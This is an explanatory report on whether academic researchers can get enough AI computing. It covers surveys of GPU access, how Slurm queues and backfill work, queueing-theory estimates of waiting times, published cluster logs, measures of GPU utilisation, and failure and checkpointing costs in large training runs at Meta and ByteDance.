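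In Britain, Zachariadis and colleagues found that barriers to supercomputing were highest for early-career researchers without an established supervisor and for fields new to it, such as biology, medicine and the social sciences. Newcomers have to manage several accounts and proposals and learn specialised software before they can run anything. This evidence is indirect, because it comes from interviews with seven organisations that run or fund computing and a survey of ten people, mostly administrators and support staff rather than researchers.

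Demand is hardest to measure when nobody designs a project because the computing it needs is unavailable to them. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that academic groups often give up on controlled experiments that require training a model from scratch. As an example of the harm to science, they cite CLIP, an influential image model from OpenAI. Researchers first attributed its gains largely to its training method, and controlled experiments showed about three years later that the method had contributed less than they thought.

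### Surveys of researchers

Surveys can reach people who never apply. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University ran the largest one on this question, surveying US AI researchers in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports 410 complete and 123 partial responses from a list of about 31,000 authors and industry staff. About two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked in universities.

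In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics, most of them PhD students, at 35 institutions. They recruited through social media, Slack and word of mouth, which may have attracted people frustrated with their GPUs. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 229 lead authors about 312 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI.

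| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gelles and colleagues | First spending priority if the project's budget doubled | 52% more staff, about 20% computing |
| Gelles and colleagues | Importance of each factor to the respondent's most significant project | 90% rated talent very or extremely important, 52% large amounts of computing |
| Gelles and colleagues | How often a lack of computing led to rejecting a project in the past two years | 43% never |
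| Gelles and colleagues | How often it led to revising a project | 76% at least sometimes |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | "How satisfied are you by your current access to GPUs?" (1 to 5) | 66% answered 3 or lower |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Monthly budget for cloud computing | 85% had none |
| Hao and colleagues | Number of GPUs used for a particular paper | Mostly 1 to 8 |

The CSET survey and *$100K or 100 Days* asked different questions, so their results don't necessarily conflict. A researcher can be short of GPUs and still prefer to spend extra money on hiring a colleague. The satisfaction scale also set a high standard, because an answer of 3 meant "I can run many but not all experiments that I wish to". With only 50 respondents, the 66% figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points even if the sample was representative.

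CSET's result also depends on what researchers had already chosen to study. One respondent said they deliberately chose projects that a lack of computing would not block. Someone who does this would report few rejected projects, however little computing they had. Gelles and colleagues found that people who already used a lot of computing worried most about getting enough, and heavy users in universities worried more than any other group. CSET therefore warned that providing more computing to everyone could widen the gap between heavy and light users.

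The 2025 survey shows that published papers often understate the computing behind them. Hao and colleagues could compare authors' survey answers with the text for 140 papers. Authors had used more GPUs than they reported in 46% of cases and fewer in 15%. Some had left out experiments, and others had run several configurations but described only one. The survey covered completed papers, so it missed projects that researchers had abandoned for lack of GPUs.

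The number of GPUs is also a poor measure of total use, because eight chips could have run for an hour or for months. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of leading papers on language processing, checked 240 papers that named their GPUs and found that only 92 had any information about how much computing the researchers had used.

### The gap between universities and industry

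University researchers write most papers on foundation models. Hao and colleagues attributed 4,851 papers from 2022 to 2024 to universities and 1,425 to companies, based on the senior author's affiliation. But companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, according to Allen and Taufer, and Epoch AI identified none from universities that year.

The measured gap between academic and industry computing depends on the unit. Gelles and colleagues found no significant difference between academics and industry researchers in the GPU-hours their most demanding project had used. However, an hour on an RTX 3090, a desktop card common in universities, provides less than a quarter of the 16-bit operations of an hour on an A100. Hao and colleagues found no clear pattern in GPU counts, but industry dominated the high end when they measured computing speed. Academics in the CSET survey were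 more likely than industry researchers to report that their needs had grown faster than their access.

Requests can't measure the gap between the computing researchers have and what they need when that gap is very large. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a typical academic could use four GPUs for a few days at a time. Four A100s running at full speed would take nearly 13,000 years to match the computation used to train xAI's Grok 4. No academic with four GPUs would plan such a project, so it would never appear in a programme's request totals.

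The evidence on academics' access to GPUs is also going out of date quickly. In November 2026, Allen and Taufer still took their figure for the number of GPUs a typical academic can use from the April 2024 survey of 50 people. If the computation used to train frontier models kept growing fivefold a year, it rose more than 60-fold between those dates.

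## How job queues work and what waiting times show

On a university cluster with 319 GPUs, the median wait in autumn 2024 was nearly two hours for a job that needed one GPU and two days for a job that needed several. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) reports these waits from 7,399 jobs over ten days. Waits this long can mean that a cluster has too few GPUs, but they can also come from free GPUs scattered across many servers, limits on each user, or a few people who submit hundreds of jobs at once.

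### From request to start

Many supercomputers use Slurm, free software that decides which job runs next and on which nodes. A user submits a script along with a request, such as two nodes with four GPUs each for six hours. Slurm normally stops a job that runs longer than the requested time.

Slurm first compares the request with the site's rules. According to *Resource Limits*, Slurm rejects a new job if the user's group already has too many jobs in the system. Other limits, such as a cap on how many GPUs a group can use at once, leave the job in the queue.

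Each waiting job has a priority. Slurm's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* gives it as a weighted sum of up to nine factors, of which these are three:

priority = w₁ × age + w₂ × fair share + w₃ × job size + …

Age is the time the job has spent in the queue. Fair share compares the computing a user was promised with what they have recently used. Job size can favour either large or small jobs. Each factor ranges from 0 to 1, and administrators choose its weight.

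Slurm halves the weight of past use every seven days by default, and some sites choose 14 days. With a 14-day half-life, 1,000 GPU-hours used four weeks ago count as 250. Under fair share, heavy users can still run jobs when the machine would otherwise be idle.

In Slurm's example, fair share has a weight of 10,000 and age a weight of 1,000. A light user with a fair-share factor of 0.8 gets 8,000 fair-share points, and a heavy user with a factor of 0.3 gets 3,000. Waiting can add at most 1,000 points, so age alone can't make up the difference. At Aalto University in Finland, fair share has a thousand times the weight of age, according to Aalto Scientific Computing's *How busy is the cluster?* NERSC, the US Department of Energy centre, relies on age instead. A job there gains one point a minute, but only two jobs per user can gain points at any time, according to NERSC's *Job Scheduling*.

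Whenever a job arrives or ends, Slurm quickly tries to start the jobs with the highest priority. Within each partition (a group of nodes with its own queue), it stops at the first job that can't start. A slower pass, called backfill, runs every 30 seconds by default and looks for lower-priority jobs that fit into the gaps.

### Why a large job waits beside free nodes

Backfill must not delay the jobs at the front of the queue. In an example that extends one from NERSC, a machine has ten nodes. At noon, job A is running on five nodes and has an hour left. Job B is first in the queue and needs all ten. Behind it are C (one node for 15 minutes), D (four nodes for 59 minutes), E (five nodes for three hours) and F (one node for 40 minutes).

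| Time | Free nodes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 5 | Slurm reserves all ten nodes for B from 13:00 and starts C and D |
| 12:15 | 1 | C ends and F starts |
| 12:55 | 1 | F ends, and no waiting job can finish by 13:00 |
| 12:59 | 5 | D ends, but starting E would delay B |
| 13:00 | 10 | A ends and B starts |

B waits an hour even though half the machine is free at noon. Without the reservation, E could take the five free nodes and another job could take A's nodes when A ended. A steady supply of small jobs could then delay B indefinitely.

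Slurm's plan depends on how accurate the time limits are. Suppose A's owner had asked for a limit of 18:00, to be safe, and A still finished at 13:00. Slurm would have planned to start B at 18:00, and would have started E at 12:59, when D ended. B would then have waited until 15:59, almost three hours longer, because another user had set a generous limit.

Inaccurate time limits are common. Sheinberg and colleagues found that only about 20% of requested durations were within a factor of two of the actual run time. About a third of jobs ran until Slurm stopped them, although some users had planned for this, for example by having the program save its progress. According to Slurm's *Scheduling Configuration Guide*, reasonably accurate limits are important for backfill to work well.

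Some sites make a job wait before it gets a reservation. According to Sigma2's *job scheduling*, a short job on Norway's national systems gets one after two hours in the queue and a normal job after four. Until then, backfill can start any other job that fits, even if this delays the waiting job. The Slurm scheduler plans one day ahead by default, but its guide recommends planning at least as far ahead as the longest time limit the site allows, because otherwise some jobs may never start.

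### How waits grow with utilisation

Utilisation here means the share of the machine that jobs have reserved, whether or not the chips are doing arithmetic. The simplest result in queueing theory is for a single server that runs one job at a time, in order of arrival. It assumes that jobs arrive at random and that their run times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long. At utilisation u,

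mean wait = mean service time × u / (1 − u)

where service time is the time a job takes to run. The mean wait is 4 service times at 80% utilisation, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. If jobs run for two hours on average, raising utilisation from 90% to 95% lengthens the mean wait from 18 hours to 38, in return for about 6% more computing.

A machine with many servers does much better, because a job can use whichever one is free first. Kunkerkar (2026), in *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters*, uses a standard approximation for k servers:

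mean wait = P × S / [k(1 − u)] × (c² + 1) / 2

S is the mean service time and P is the probability that all k servers are busy when a job arrives. The last factor corrects for uneven run times, with c as their standard deviation divided by their mean. With one server and exponential run times, P equals u and c equals 1, which gives the simpler formula. For exponential run times, the mean waits in service times are:

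| Utilisation | 1 server | 10 servers | 100 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 19 | 1.65 | 0.10 |

By this calculation, a cluster with hundreds of GPUs should have almost no queue at 90% utilisation. But the run times of real jobs can vary widely. If nine out of ten jobs take an hour and the tenth takes 50 hours, the correction for uneven run times multiplies the wait by 3.6. Large jobs also reduce the effective number of servers. A machine with 100 nodes behaves like ten servers if every job needs ten nodes, and like one server if every job needs all 100.

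Jobs can also wait for memory while GPUs are idle. Suppose a cluster has 64 GPUs and 2,000 gigabytes of ordinary memory, and each job requests one GPU and 100 gigabytes. Only 20 jobs fit at once, so 44 GPUs are idle even if more jobs are queued.

The formula has no finite answer at 100% utilisation. If people keep submitting more work than a machine can do, the queue grows until some of them give up, so the wait depends partly on how patient they are.

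Kunkerkar tested the approximation on Kueue, a program that manages job queues on cloud-style clusters. The approximation overestimated waits by a factor of 2.3 to 18. One likely reason is that it assumes jobs start strictly in order of arrival, while Kueue can let other jobs pass one that doesn't fit. A running average of recent waits predicted waits better. The formula is more useful for showing how steeply waits rise as a machine fills up than for predicting when a job will start.

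### Measuring a wait

A job's queue wait is the time between its submission and its start. Waits vary so much that a typical wait is a poor guide to the longest ones. The University of Chicago's *Responsiveness*, a page for its cluster's users, therefore tracks the 90th and 99th percentiles as well as the median. In its example, a cluster has a median wait of five minutes and a 99th percentile of twelve hours. One job in a hundred would wait at least twelve hours, so users couldn't rely on the cluster for urgent work.

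A two-hour wait matters more for a short job than for a long one. A measure called slowdown accounts for this:

slowdown = (wait + run time) / run time

After a two-hour wait, a ten-minute job has a slowdown of 13 and a 24-hour job has a slowdown of 1.08. Jobs that crash within a second can have very large slowdowns, so researchers often use a bounded version of the measure that treats every run as lasting at least a minimum time, such as ten seconds.

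Median waiting times are misleading because they give every job the same weight. On the university cluster, 95% of jobs requested a single GPU, so the median would mostly reflect those jobs. Suppose 95 one-GPU jobs wait two hours each and five eight-GPU jobs wait 48 hours each. The median is two hours, but the average wait per requested GPU is almost 16 hours. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster used to develop language models, also found that most jobs were small, while large jobs used most of the GPU time.

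Mean waiting times can mislead because they depend on how users divide their work into jobs. Suppose a user submits 100 one-hour jobs at once and ten can run at a time. The first ten start immediately and the last ten wait nine hours, for a mean wait of 4.5 hours. If the user had combined them into ten ten-hour jobs, all would have started immediately and the mean wait would have been zero, but the work would have finished at the same time.

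### What recent logs show

Such bursts explain much of the waiting on Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer. *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?* (Garénaux and Bodin, 2026) analysed about 80,000 jobs from one week in October 2025 and 95,000 from one week in March 2026. It counted jobs as a burst if the same user submitted them to the same partition within five minutes and requested the same number of cores and GPUs for each. Fewer than 150 bursts, each with more than 100 jobs, contained 50% to 60% of all jobs.

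For more than 40% of jobs, the correlation between waiting time and the job's position in its burst was above 0.8. In every partition, 80% of users accounted for less than 10% of the total waiting time.

Garénaux and Bodin then removed the long bursts with the strongest correlations, which eliminated most of the long waits. Roughly half of the remaining jobs started within 45 seconds. In the H100 partition, 37% of the October jobs in their comparison started that quickly, even though the partition was more than 90% occupied on average. The formula for many servers suggests that small jobs should have short waits like these.

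They interpret the pattern as a penalty that the scheduler applies to bulk submissions. Fair share is an unlikely cause, because Jean Zay uses a 14-day half-life and one user's waits became short again between bursts even as that user's recorded usage rose. But waits also rise with position if the machine can't start all the jobs at once, as in the example of 100 jobs. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that the scheduler treats bursts differently.

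Most of the other published logs are older or report less about waiting:

- *Interactive and Urgent HPC* (2026) covers a year of jobs at GWDG, a German computing centre.
- Wilkinson, Maheshwari and Ferreira da Silva, in *Unveiling User Behavior on Summit Login Nodes as a User*, sampled the queue of Summit, then a leading US supercomputer, every hour.
- *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) describes Helios, which belongs to the Chinese AI company SenseTime.
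- Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads*, studied Philly, a Microsoft service for training AI models.

| System | Period | Jobs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWDG | One year | 3.5 million | Interactive jobs start much sooner than others |
| Summit | 2020–2021 | 1.78 million | On average, 529 jobs submitted and 81 running |
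| Helios | Published 2021 | 1.58 million GPU jobs | Largest job used 2,048 GPUs, against 128 on Philly |
| Philly | October–December 2017 | 96,260 | Scattered GPUs cause about 80% of waiting time |

Little's law gives a rough estimate of the mean wait on Summit. It states that the average number of jobs waiting equals the arrival rate multiplied by the mean wait. Summit received about 102 jobs an hour. If all 529 submitted jobs were waiting, the mean wait was 5.2 hours. If the 529 included the 81 running jobs and the 90 listed as completed, the mean wait was 3.5 hours. As on Jean Zay, a few people had a large effect on the average, since 29 of the 1,967 users submitted more than half of the jobs.

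### Why jobs wait

When there are too few chips, nearly every node is busy and even small jobs wait. In October 2025, occupancy had a clear effect on waiting times in one of Jean Zay's older GPU partitions. Jobs that started within 45 seconds arrived when 61% of the partition was busy on average, while jobs that waited longer arrived when 89% was busy. In the H100 partition the figures were 91% and 92%, so occupancy explained little of the difference between short and long waits.

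Free GPUs can also be too scattered to use. Programs that train a model on several GPUs usually need all of them at once, and they run faster if the GPUs are in the same server or close together. Jeon and colleagues separated delays on Philly caused by a group using up its quota from those caused by free GPUs being too spread out. Scattered GPUs accounted for 59% of delays for jobs with two to four GPUs, 74% for jobs with five to eight, and 98% for jobs with more than eight.

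When two-thirds of Philly's GPUs were in use, fewer than 4.5% of its servers were completely empty, whereas perfect packing would have left a third of them empty. After several failed attempts to place a job on GPUs that were close together, Philly's scheduler accepted GPUs that were further apart, which shortened the wait but made the job run less efficiently. Letting small jobs go first did little harm, because in 85% of the cases involving jobs with five or more GPUs, the small job used idle GPUs without delaying the larger one.

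Reservations and limits on users and groups can hold back a job even when suitable nodes are free. Shanghai AI Laboratory's Acme datacentre has two clusters for language models, with 2,288 and 2,416 GPUs, and *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that its scheduler reserves a quota for large training runs. If nobody else can borrow the unused part of the quota, small jobs may wait while GPUs are idle. Similarly, NSC's *Why your job is not starting*, written for users of a Swedish supercomputer centre, explains that a job won't start before a planned maintenance shutdown unless its time limit allows it to finish first.

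Users sometimes lengthen their own waits by requesting more cores or memory than their jobs use. Collins's *Diagnosing Wasted Resources from User Facing Portals on the National Clusters* presents Canadian cases in which such jobs waited between 16 hours and more than a week. Cutting the waste let these users get much more work done. Collins chose the cases by hand, so they don't show how common the problem is.

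Deadlines are a plausible cause of congestion, but the evidence is weak. Garénaux and Bodin suggest that high demand on Jean Zay may partly reflect the end of allocation periods in October and April, when projects have a reason to use up their remaining time. Data from two separate weeks aren't enough to test this. Testing it properly would require comparing the weeks before and after several deadlines, and checking whether more users were active or the same users were submitting more jobs.

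### Which log fields tell the causes apart

Slurm displays a reason for each waiting job. According to Slurm's *Job Reason Codes*, "Resources" means that the nodes or other resources the job needs are unavailable, and "Priority" means that jobs with higher priority are ahead of it. Other codes identify limits, unfinished earlier jobs and broken nodes. Slurm shows only one reason at a time, even if several apply.

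Slurm's permanent job records keep only the last reason a job waited other than "Resources" or "Priority", according to the manual for *sacct*, the command that retrieves them. An analyst who wants to distinguish a full machine from one with scattered free GPUs must therefore either save the reasons while jobs are waiting or reconstruct which nodes were busy at each moment.

| Cause | Evidence in the records |
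|---|---|
| Too few chips | Start and end times and node lists show nearly every suitable node in use |
| Scattered chips | The same fields show enough free GPUs in total, but too few on any one server |
| Limits on a user or group | The stored reason begins with "Assoc", "QOS" or "Max" |
| Reserved nodes | The list of reservations shows free nodes that the job could not use |
| Bursts | One user submits many jobs of the same size within minutes |
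| Deadlines | Submissions from many projects rise before a known date |

The measured wait also depends on whether it is counted from when a job was submitted or from when it became eligible to run. Suppose a user submits a job at noon on Friday and asks Slurm not to start it before noon on Monday. If it starts at 2 p.m. on Monday, 74 hours have passed since submission, but the job competed for nodes for only two of them. Slurm records these two hours in a field called "Planned". Another field shows whether backfill started the job, so analysts can check how much small jobs benefit from the gaps.

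### Predicting a start time

Slurm can estimate when a waiting job will start, but the estimate often changes. NERSC notes that the scheduler rebuilds its plan from scratch in every cycle, so one new high-priority job can rearrange the whole queue. Estimates also change when jobs end early. Aalto Scientific Computing has tried to give its users estimates and concluded that it can't do so in the way users want.

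Whitton, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Are We There Yet?*, found that machine-learning models improved on the scheduler's estimates of waiting time by a factor of 4.1. If that factor applied to the average error, an estimate that was wrong by ten hours would be wrong by about two and a half. They attribute the scheduler's poor estimates to users' inaccurate time limits. The test used simulated data based on real job records, so the gain could be different on a working machine. An earlier stage of the project, described in Whitton's *Are we there yet?*, used 2018 and 2022 records from Grizzly, a cluster at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States.

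*Hyperion* (2026) reports a model that explained 87% of the variation in waiting times on a research cluster. The data covered 4.9 million jobs from 2018 to 2023, exported from XDMoD, software that collects job records from US national systems and many university clusters. The model needed only the submission time, the queue and the size of the request. Adding the user's identity didn't improve it.

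That seems to conflict with the evidence from Jean Zay, where waits depended heavily on individual users. The submission time may already identify a burst, which could explain the difference. Garénaux and Bodin warn that a model trained on some jobs from a burst and tested on others from the same burst can score well without learning to predict new situations. Training on earlier months and predicting later ones would be a stricter test.

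The state of the queue when a job arrives could also help predict its wait. For systems at the Texas Advanced Computing Center, *Toward Smart Scheduling in Tapis* (2024) reconstructed how many jobs were waiting and running at each submission, and the total minutes they had requested. Multiplying each job's minutes by its number of nodes would measure the load better, because a 100-node job occupies far more of the machine than a one-node job with the same time limit.

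### Demand that never reaches the log

Queue logs contain only the jobs that people decided to submit. Sheinberg and colleagues suggest that long waits for several GPUs may push users towards single-GPU jobs. If ten researchers each shrink an experiment to fit on one GPU, the log will contain ten fairly short waits instead of ten long ones. The median wait could then fall even as the shortage gets worse.

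Some attempts to get computing time also disappear from the statistics. Slurm rejects submissions above certain limits, so these never enter the queue. If a user cancels a job after three days of waiting, an analysis that includes only jobs with a start time omits it. When Slurm puts an interrupted job back in the queue, it resets the submission time, and the original time appears only if the analyst asks for duplicate records.

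Analysts may remove long waits from the data. The GWDG data exclude a handful of jobs that waited more than 500 hours. *Interactive and Urgent HPC* attributes these waits to special circumstances. Removing so few of the 3.5 million jobs hardly affects the median, but it hides the longest waits. Other jobs can never start, for example because they request more GPUs than any permitted set of nodes contains. Kunkerkar recommends separating these from the rest because including them makes the average wait meaningless.

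## How much allocated computing is idle or lost to failures

A cluster can be almost fully booked while its chips do only a small fraction of the arithmetic they could do. On Polaris, one of the supercomputers that INCITE allocates, about three-quarters of jobs in 2024 used their GPUs for half of their running time or less. Large AI training runs keep their chips much busier, but they lose time to hardware failures, which become more frequent as the number of chips grows.

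### Three meanings of utilisation

"Utilisation" can mean the share of chip-hours that jobs have reserved, the share of time the chips spend running a program, or their arithmetic speed as a share of its peak. For example, jobs might reserve 95% of a cluster's GPU-hours, with the GPUs active for 60% of that reserved time and running at 30% of peak speed while active.

| Quantity | Share of the previous row | Share of the whole cluster |
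|---|---|---|
| Reserved GPU-hours | – | 95% |
| Active GPU-hours | 60% | 57% |
| Arithmetic, compared with peak | 30% | 17% |

An administrator could truthfully describe this cluster as 95%, 57% or 17% utilised.

Nvidia's standard monitoring tools measure activity as the share of time in which at least one program is running on the GPU. An H100 therefore counts as fully active while a program is using only one of its 132 multiprocessors.

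AI developers usually report a stricter measure, model FLOP utilisation:

model FLOP utilisation = operations per second that the model requires / (number of chips × peak speed)

Time that chips spend waiting for each other lowers this figure. A low value doesn't always mean waste, because memory bandwidth may limit the program.

### Measurements from universities and national centres

King's College London's *HPC and Sustainability* (2026) analyses 2.9 million jobs on the university's cluster. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (Cornelius, Cross and colleagues, 2025) studies Polaris, and *Generic and ML Workloads in an HPC Datacenter* (Chu, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) studies Lisa, a cluster at the Dutch national centre SURF. *Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage* (Weakley, Michael and colleagues) and *AI-Enabling Workloads on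 Large-Scale GPU-Accelerated System* (Li, Arora and colleagues) cover American university systems.

| System | Period | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| King's College London | July–December 2025 | Reserved CPU time in use, average job | 60% |
| Polaris | 2024 | GPU power as a share of the maximum | about 25% |
| Lisa | June–November 2022 | GPU power as a share of the maximum | 23–34% |
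| Indiana University | July 2020–March 2023 | Reserved GPU time with any activity, average job | 11% |
| MIT SuperCloud, 448 GPUs | 125 days, published 2022 | Running time with the GPU active, median job | 84% |

The average job's efficiency is a poor guide to how much of a cluster is idle, because most jobs are small. At King's, jobs that requested one CPU kept it busy 82% of the time on average, while jobs that requested several used 32% of the CPU time they reserved. Many programs can't split their work across several CPUs, or do so only if the user changes a setting. Jobs that requested several CPUs made up 42% of the total but requested about 92% of the CPUs. If run times and efficiency didn't vary with size within each group, jobs used about 36% of all reserved CPU time.

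Memory requests were even further from actual use. The average job used 19% of the memory requested for it. Just 25 people submitted about 37,000 jobs with memory requests of more than a tebibyte (about 1,100 gigabytes) each, and those jobs typically used less than a thousandth of that.

At Indiana, 53% of the 295,470 jobs that requested a GPU never used it. Weakley and colleagues suggest that many of these came from beginners, since several peaks in submissions coincided with the start of a semester. Excluding the jobs that never used a GPU raises average GPU utilization from 11% to 26%. The average weights every job equally, so it could hide a few long, efficient jobs that accounted for most of the GPU time.

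The high figure for MIT SuperCloud counts any activity. Li and colleagues also measured how heavily jobs used the GPU's processors, and the median was only 16%. People who used many GPU-hours tended to use the chips more fully, so weighting jobs by GPU-hours would probably raise the median.

Power readings are a rough check on these activity figures. The four GPUs in a Polaris node draw about 200 watts when idle and up to 1,600 at full power. Cornelius and colleagues found that jobs typically drew about 400 watts, 14% of the way from idle to full power.

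On Lisa, about half of the energy went to jobs that didn't finish successfully, but not all of it was wasted. Jobs that reached their time limit accounted for over a quarter of the running time, and some of them may have saved useful results before they were stopped. Researchers also stop some training runs early because the model isn't learning well, which saves computing time.

### Large AI training runs

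Developers of large models report effective training time, the share of elapsed time that a job spends making progress. It excludes restarts and repeated work but doesn't measure how fast the chips run while training, so readers also need model FLOP utilisation.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the model FLOP utilisation of MegaScale, a system at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the company's effective training time. Meta's figures come from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026).

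| Run | GPUs | Arithmetic as a share of peak | Effective training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, MegaScale | 12,288 | 55% | – |
| ByteDance, three-month run | 9,600 | – | up to 97% |
| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 | – | 95–97% |
| Meta, large-scale test | about 98,000 | 46% | 80% (estimated) |

Meta measured 450 trillion operations per second on each H100, which is 46% of the chip's dense FP16 peak of 989 trillion. This assumes the test used FP16 arithmetic; if it used FP8, the share would be 23%. Multiplying 46% by the effective training time of 80% gives about 36% of peak over the whole run.

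Bug.hr's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1* cites a report by The Information that xAI's Colossus achieved about 11% of its peak performance, compared with about 40% at rival laboratories. This figure is second-hand, but a separate Bloomberg investigation offers a plausible explanation. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports Bloomberg's finding that communication delays and mismatched chips caused problems when SpaceX tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Chips that train a model together have to wait for the slowest one. If one chip in ten runs at half speed and every chip gets an equal share of the work, the whole job runs at half speed.

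Better software can substantially increase utilisation on the same hardware. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance's engineers raised model FLOP utilisation by 25% in one production run and 58% in another by continuing to improve their code during the runs.

### Why larger jobs fail more often

In most large training runs, all the chips exchange results after every step. If one chip fails, the whole job stops and restarts from its last saved copy, called a checkpoint. Suppose each of N chips fails independently at a rate λ. Failures then occur somewhere in the job at a rate Nλ, and the mean time between them is

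M = 1 / (Nλ)

so doubling the number of chips halves the time between failures.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run for the largest Llama 3 model, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. Individual chips were fairly reliable, since this rate is equivalent to one interruption per GPU every 5.8 years. At the same rate per chip, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every half hour.

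GPU problems caused about 59% of the interruptions, which works out to about one GPU fault per chip every ten years. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives a similar figure, an average of nine years between failures for a GPU. Meta still achieved more than 90% effective training time. Automated systems handled nearly all the interruptions, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

Earlier jobs failed far more often for their size. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that training of Meta's OPT-175B was interrupted more than 40 times in two weeks on 992 GPUs, and that failures consumed 56% of total time. That is about one interruption every eight hours, similar to the 7.9 hours that *TrainMover* (2024) gives for a 1,024-GPU job at Meta. Scaling those 7.9 hours to 16,384 GPUs by the 1/N rule would predict a failure every half hour.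 Llama 3 ran about six times as long between interruptions, so the rule is reliable only for comparing jobs with similar hardware and software.

In Meta's newer data, a job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, down from 3.8 for Llama 3, assuming eight GPUs per server. At the lower rate, a job on 98,000 GPUs would fail about every 50 minutes. But Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes at around 100,000 GPUs, nearly three times the expected rate. One possible reason is that the largest jobs span several buildings and depend on more shared network equipment, so their faults aren't independent.

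Some faults are harder to deal with than a crash because they produce wrong numbers without an error message. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, engineers traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical problems to seven servers, and some of the investigations took several days.

### How often to save progress

Saving too often wastes time on saving, while saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. If a save stops training for a time s, the job saves at intervals of t, and failures occur every M on average, then

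share of time lost ≈ s/t + t/(2M)

The second term arises because a failure destroys half an interval's work on average. The sum is smallest when

t = √(2sM)

This is the Young–Daly rule, and the loss at that interval is √(2s/M). Applying it to Llama 3's failure rate gives these results:

| GPUs | Time between failures | Save time | Best interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 1 minute | 19 minutes | 10% |
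| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 1 second | 2.5 minutes | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 1 minute | 8 minutes | 26% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 1 second | 1 minute | 3.3% |

If each save took one minute, a job on 100,000 GPUs would lose about a quarter of its time, not counting the time needed to restart.

Newer methods shorten the pause. *FailBench* (Aljbab, 2026) lists copies held in memory, background disk writes, and saves made only when an interruption is about to happen. ByteDance's system copies the model from the GPUs to ordinary memory while training continues, then sends a backup to machines that are unlikely to fail at the same time. In tests on up to 16,384 GPUs, this reduced the pause from 7–13 seconds to 0.01–0.04 seconds. ByteDance could then save after every training step and lose less than 1% of training speed. Saving that often with the conventional method would have cut the speed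 by more than half.

Restarts also take longer as jobs grow, and faster saving doesn't shorten them. At Meta, setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. A full restart at the larger scale took up to ten minutes. If a failure occurs every 18 minutes, a ten-minute restart leaves eight minutes for training, or 44% of the time. The useful share would be even lower, because this doesn't count the work lost since the last save. Meta normally saves every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, which means many failures would occur before the next save.

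Meta's solution is to divide the job into 12 groups of 8,192 GPUs, each with a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, its group restarts while the other 11 continue. The restarted group then copies the current model directly from a working group instead of returning to an old checkpoint. In each 18-minute cycle, the job trains at full speed for eight minutes, runs with 11 groups for seven, and stops for three:

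(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

The three-minute stop comes from a single short test at full scale. Meta also checked whether temporarily losing groups harms the finished model and found no significant effect, but it ran those experiments on only 256 GPUs.

### How much capacity better use could supply

Filling unreserved hours adds little on a busy system. A cluster that is already 90% reserved could gain at most 11%, and would gain less in practice. EXCELLERAT's *Engaging Supercomputer Users to Optimize Workloads and Reduce Waste* examines a French research cluster that is often more than 90% reserved. It estimates that more accurate time requests and fewer jobs that crash immediately could raise output by about 5%. Preventing jobs from losing unsaved work at their time limit could add another 1%.

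Using reserved chips more fully could add much more. If GPUs were active for 80% of their reserved time instead of 60%, and ran equally fast while active, the cluster would do a third more work. Centres can do this by moving jobs that never use a GPU to ordinary nodes, or by letting several small jobs share one GPU, though jobs that share can slow each other down when they need the same part of the chip at the same time. Fuller use wouldn't remove the most severe shortages. Even if every Canadian project had needed only half as much GPU time in 2025, requests would still have exceeded capacity by about 15%.

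Well-run AI companies have less idle time to recover. Eliminating all failures from a job with 95–97% effective training time would add at most 5% to its useful computing. Raising the job's arithmetic speed from 40% to 55% of peak would add 38%, roughly as much as a year of growth in FP16 speed per dollar, but a company could make that gain only once. For a developer at 11% of peak, reaching 40% would be like having 3.6 times as many chips.

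Some idle capacity is worth keeping because it shortens waits. On MIT SuperCloud, 70% of GPU jobs started within a minute, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the centre buying enough hardware to meet demand. As a machine approaches full reservation, waits rise much faster than output. Delaying someone who is testing a program interactively can cost more than leaving a chip idle. At the November 2026 rent of $2.95 an hour, an hour of idle H100 time costs about as much as four minutes of work by a researcher paid $50 an hour.

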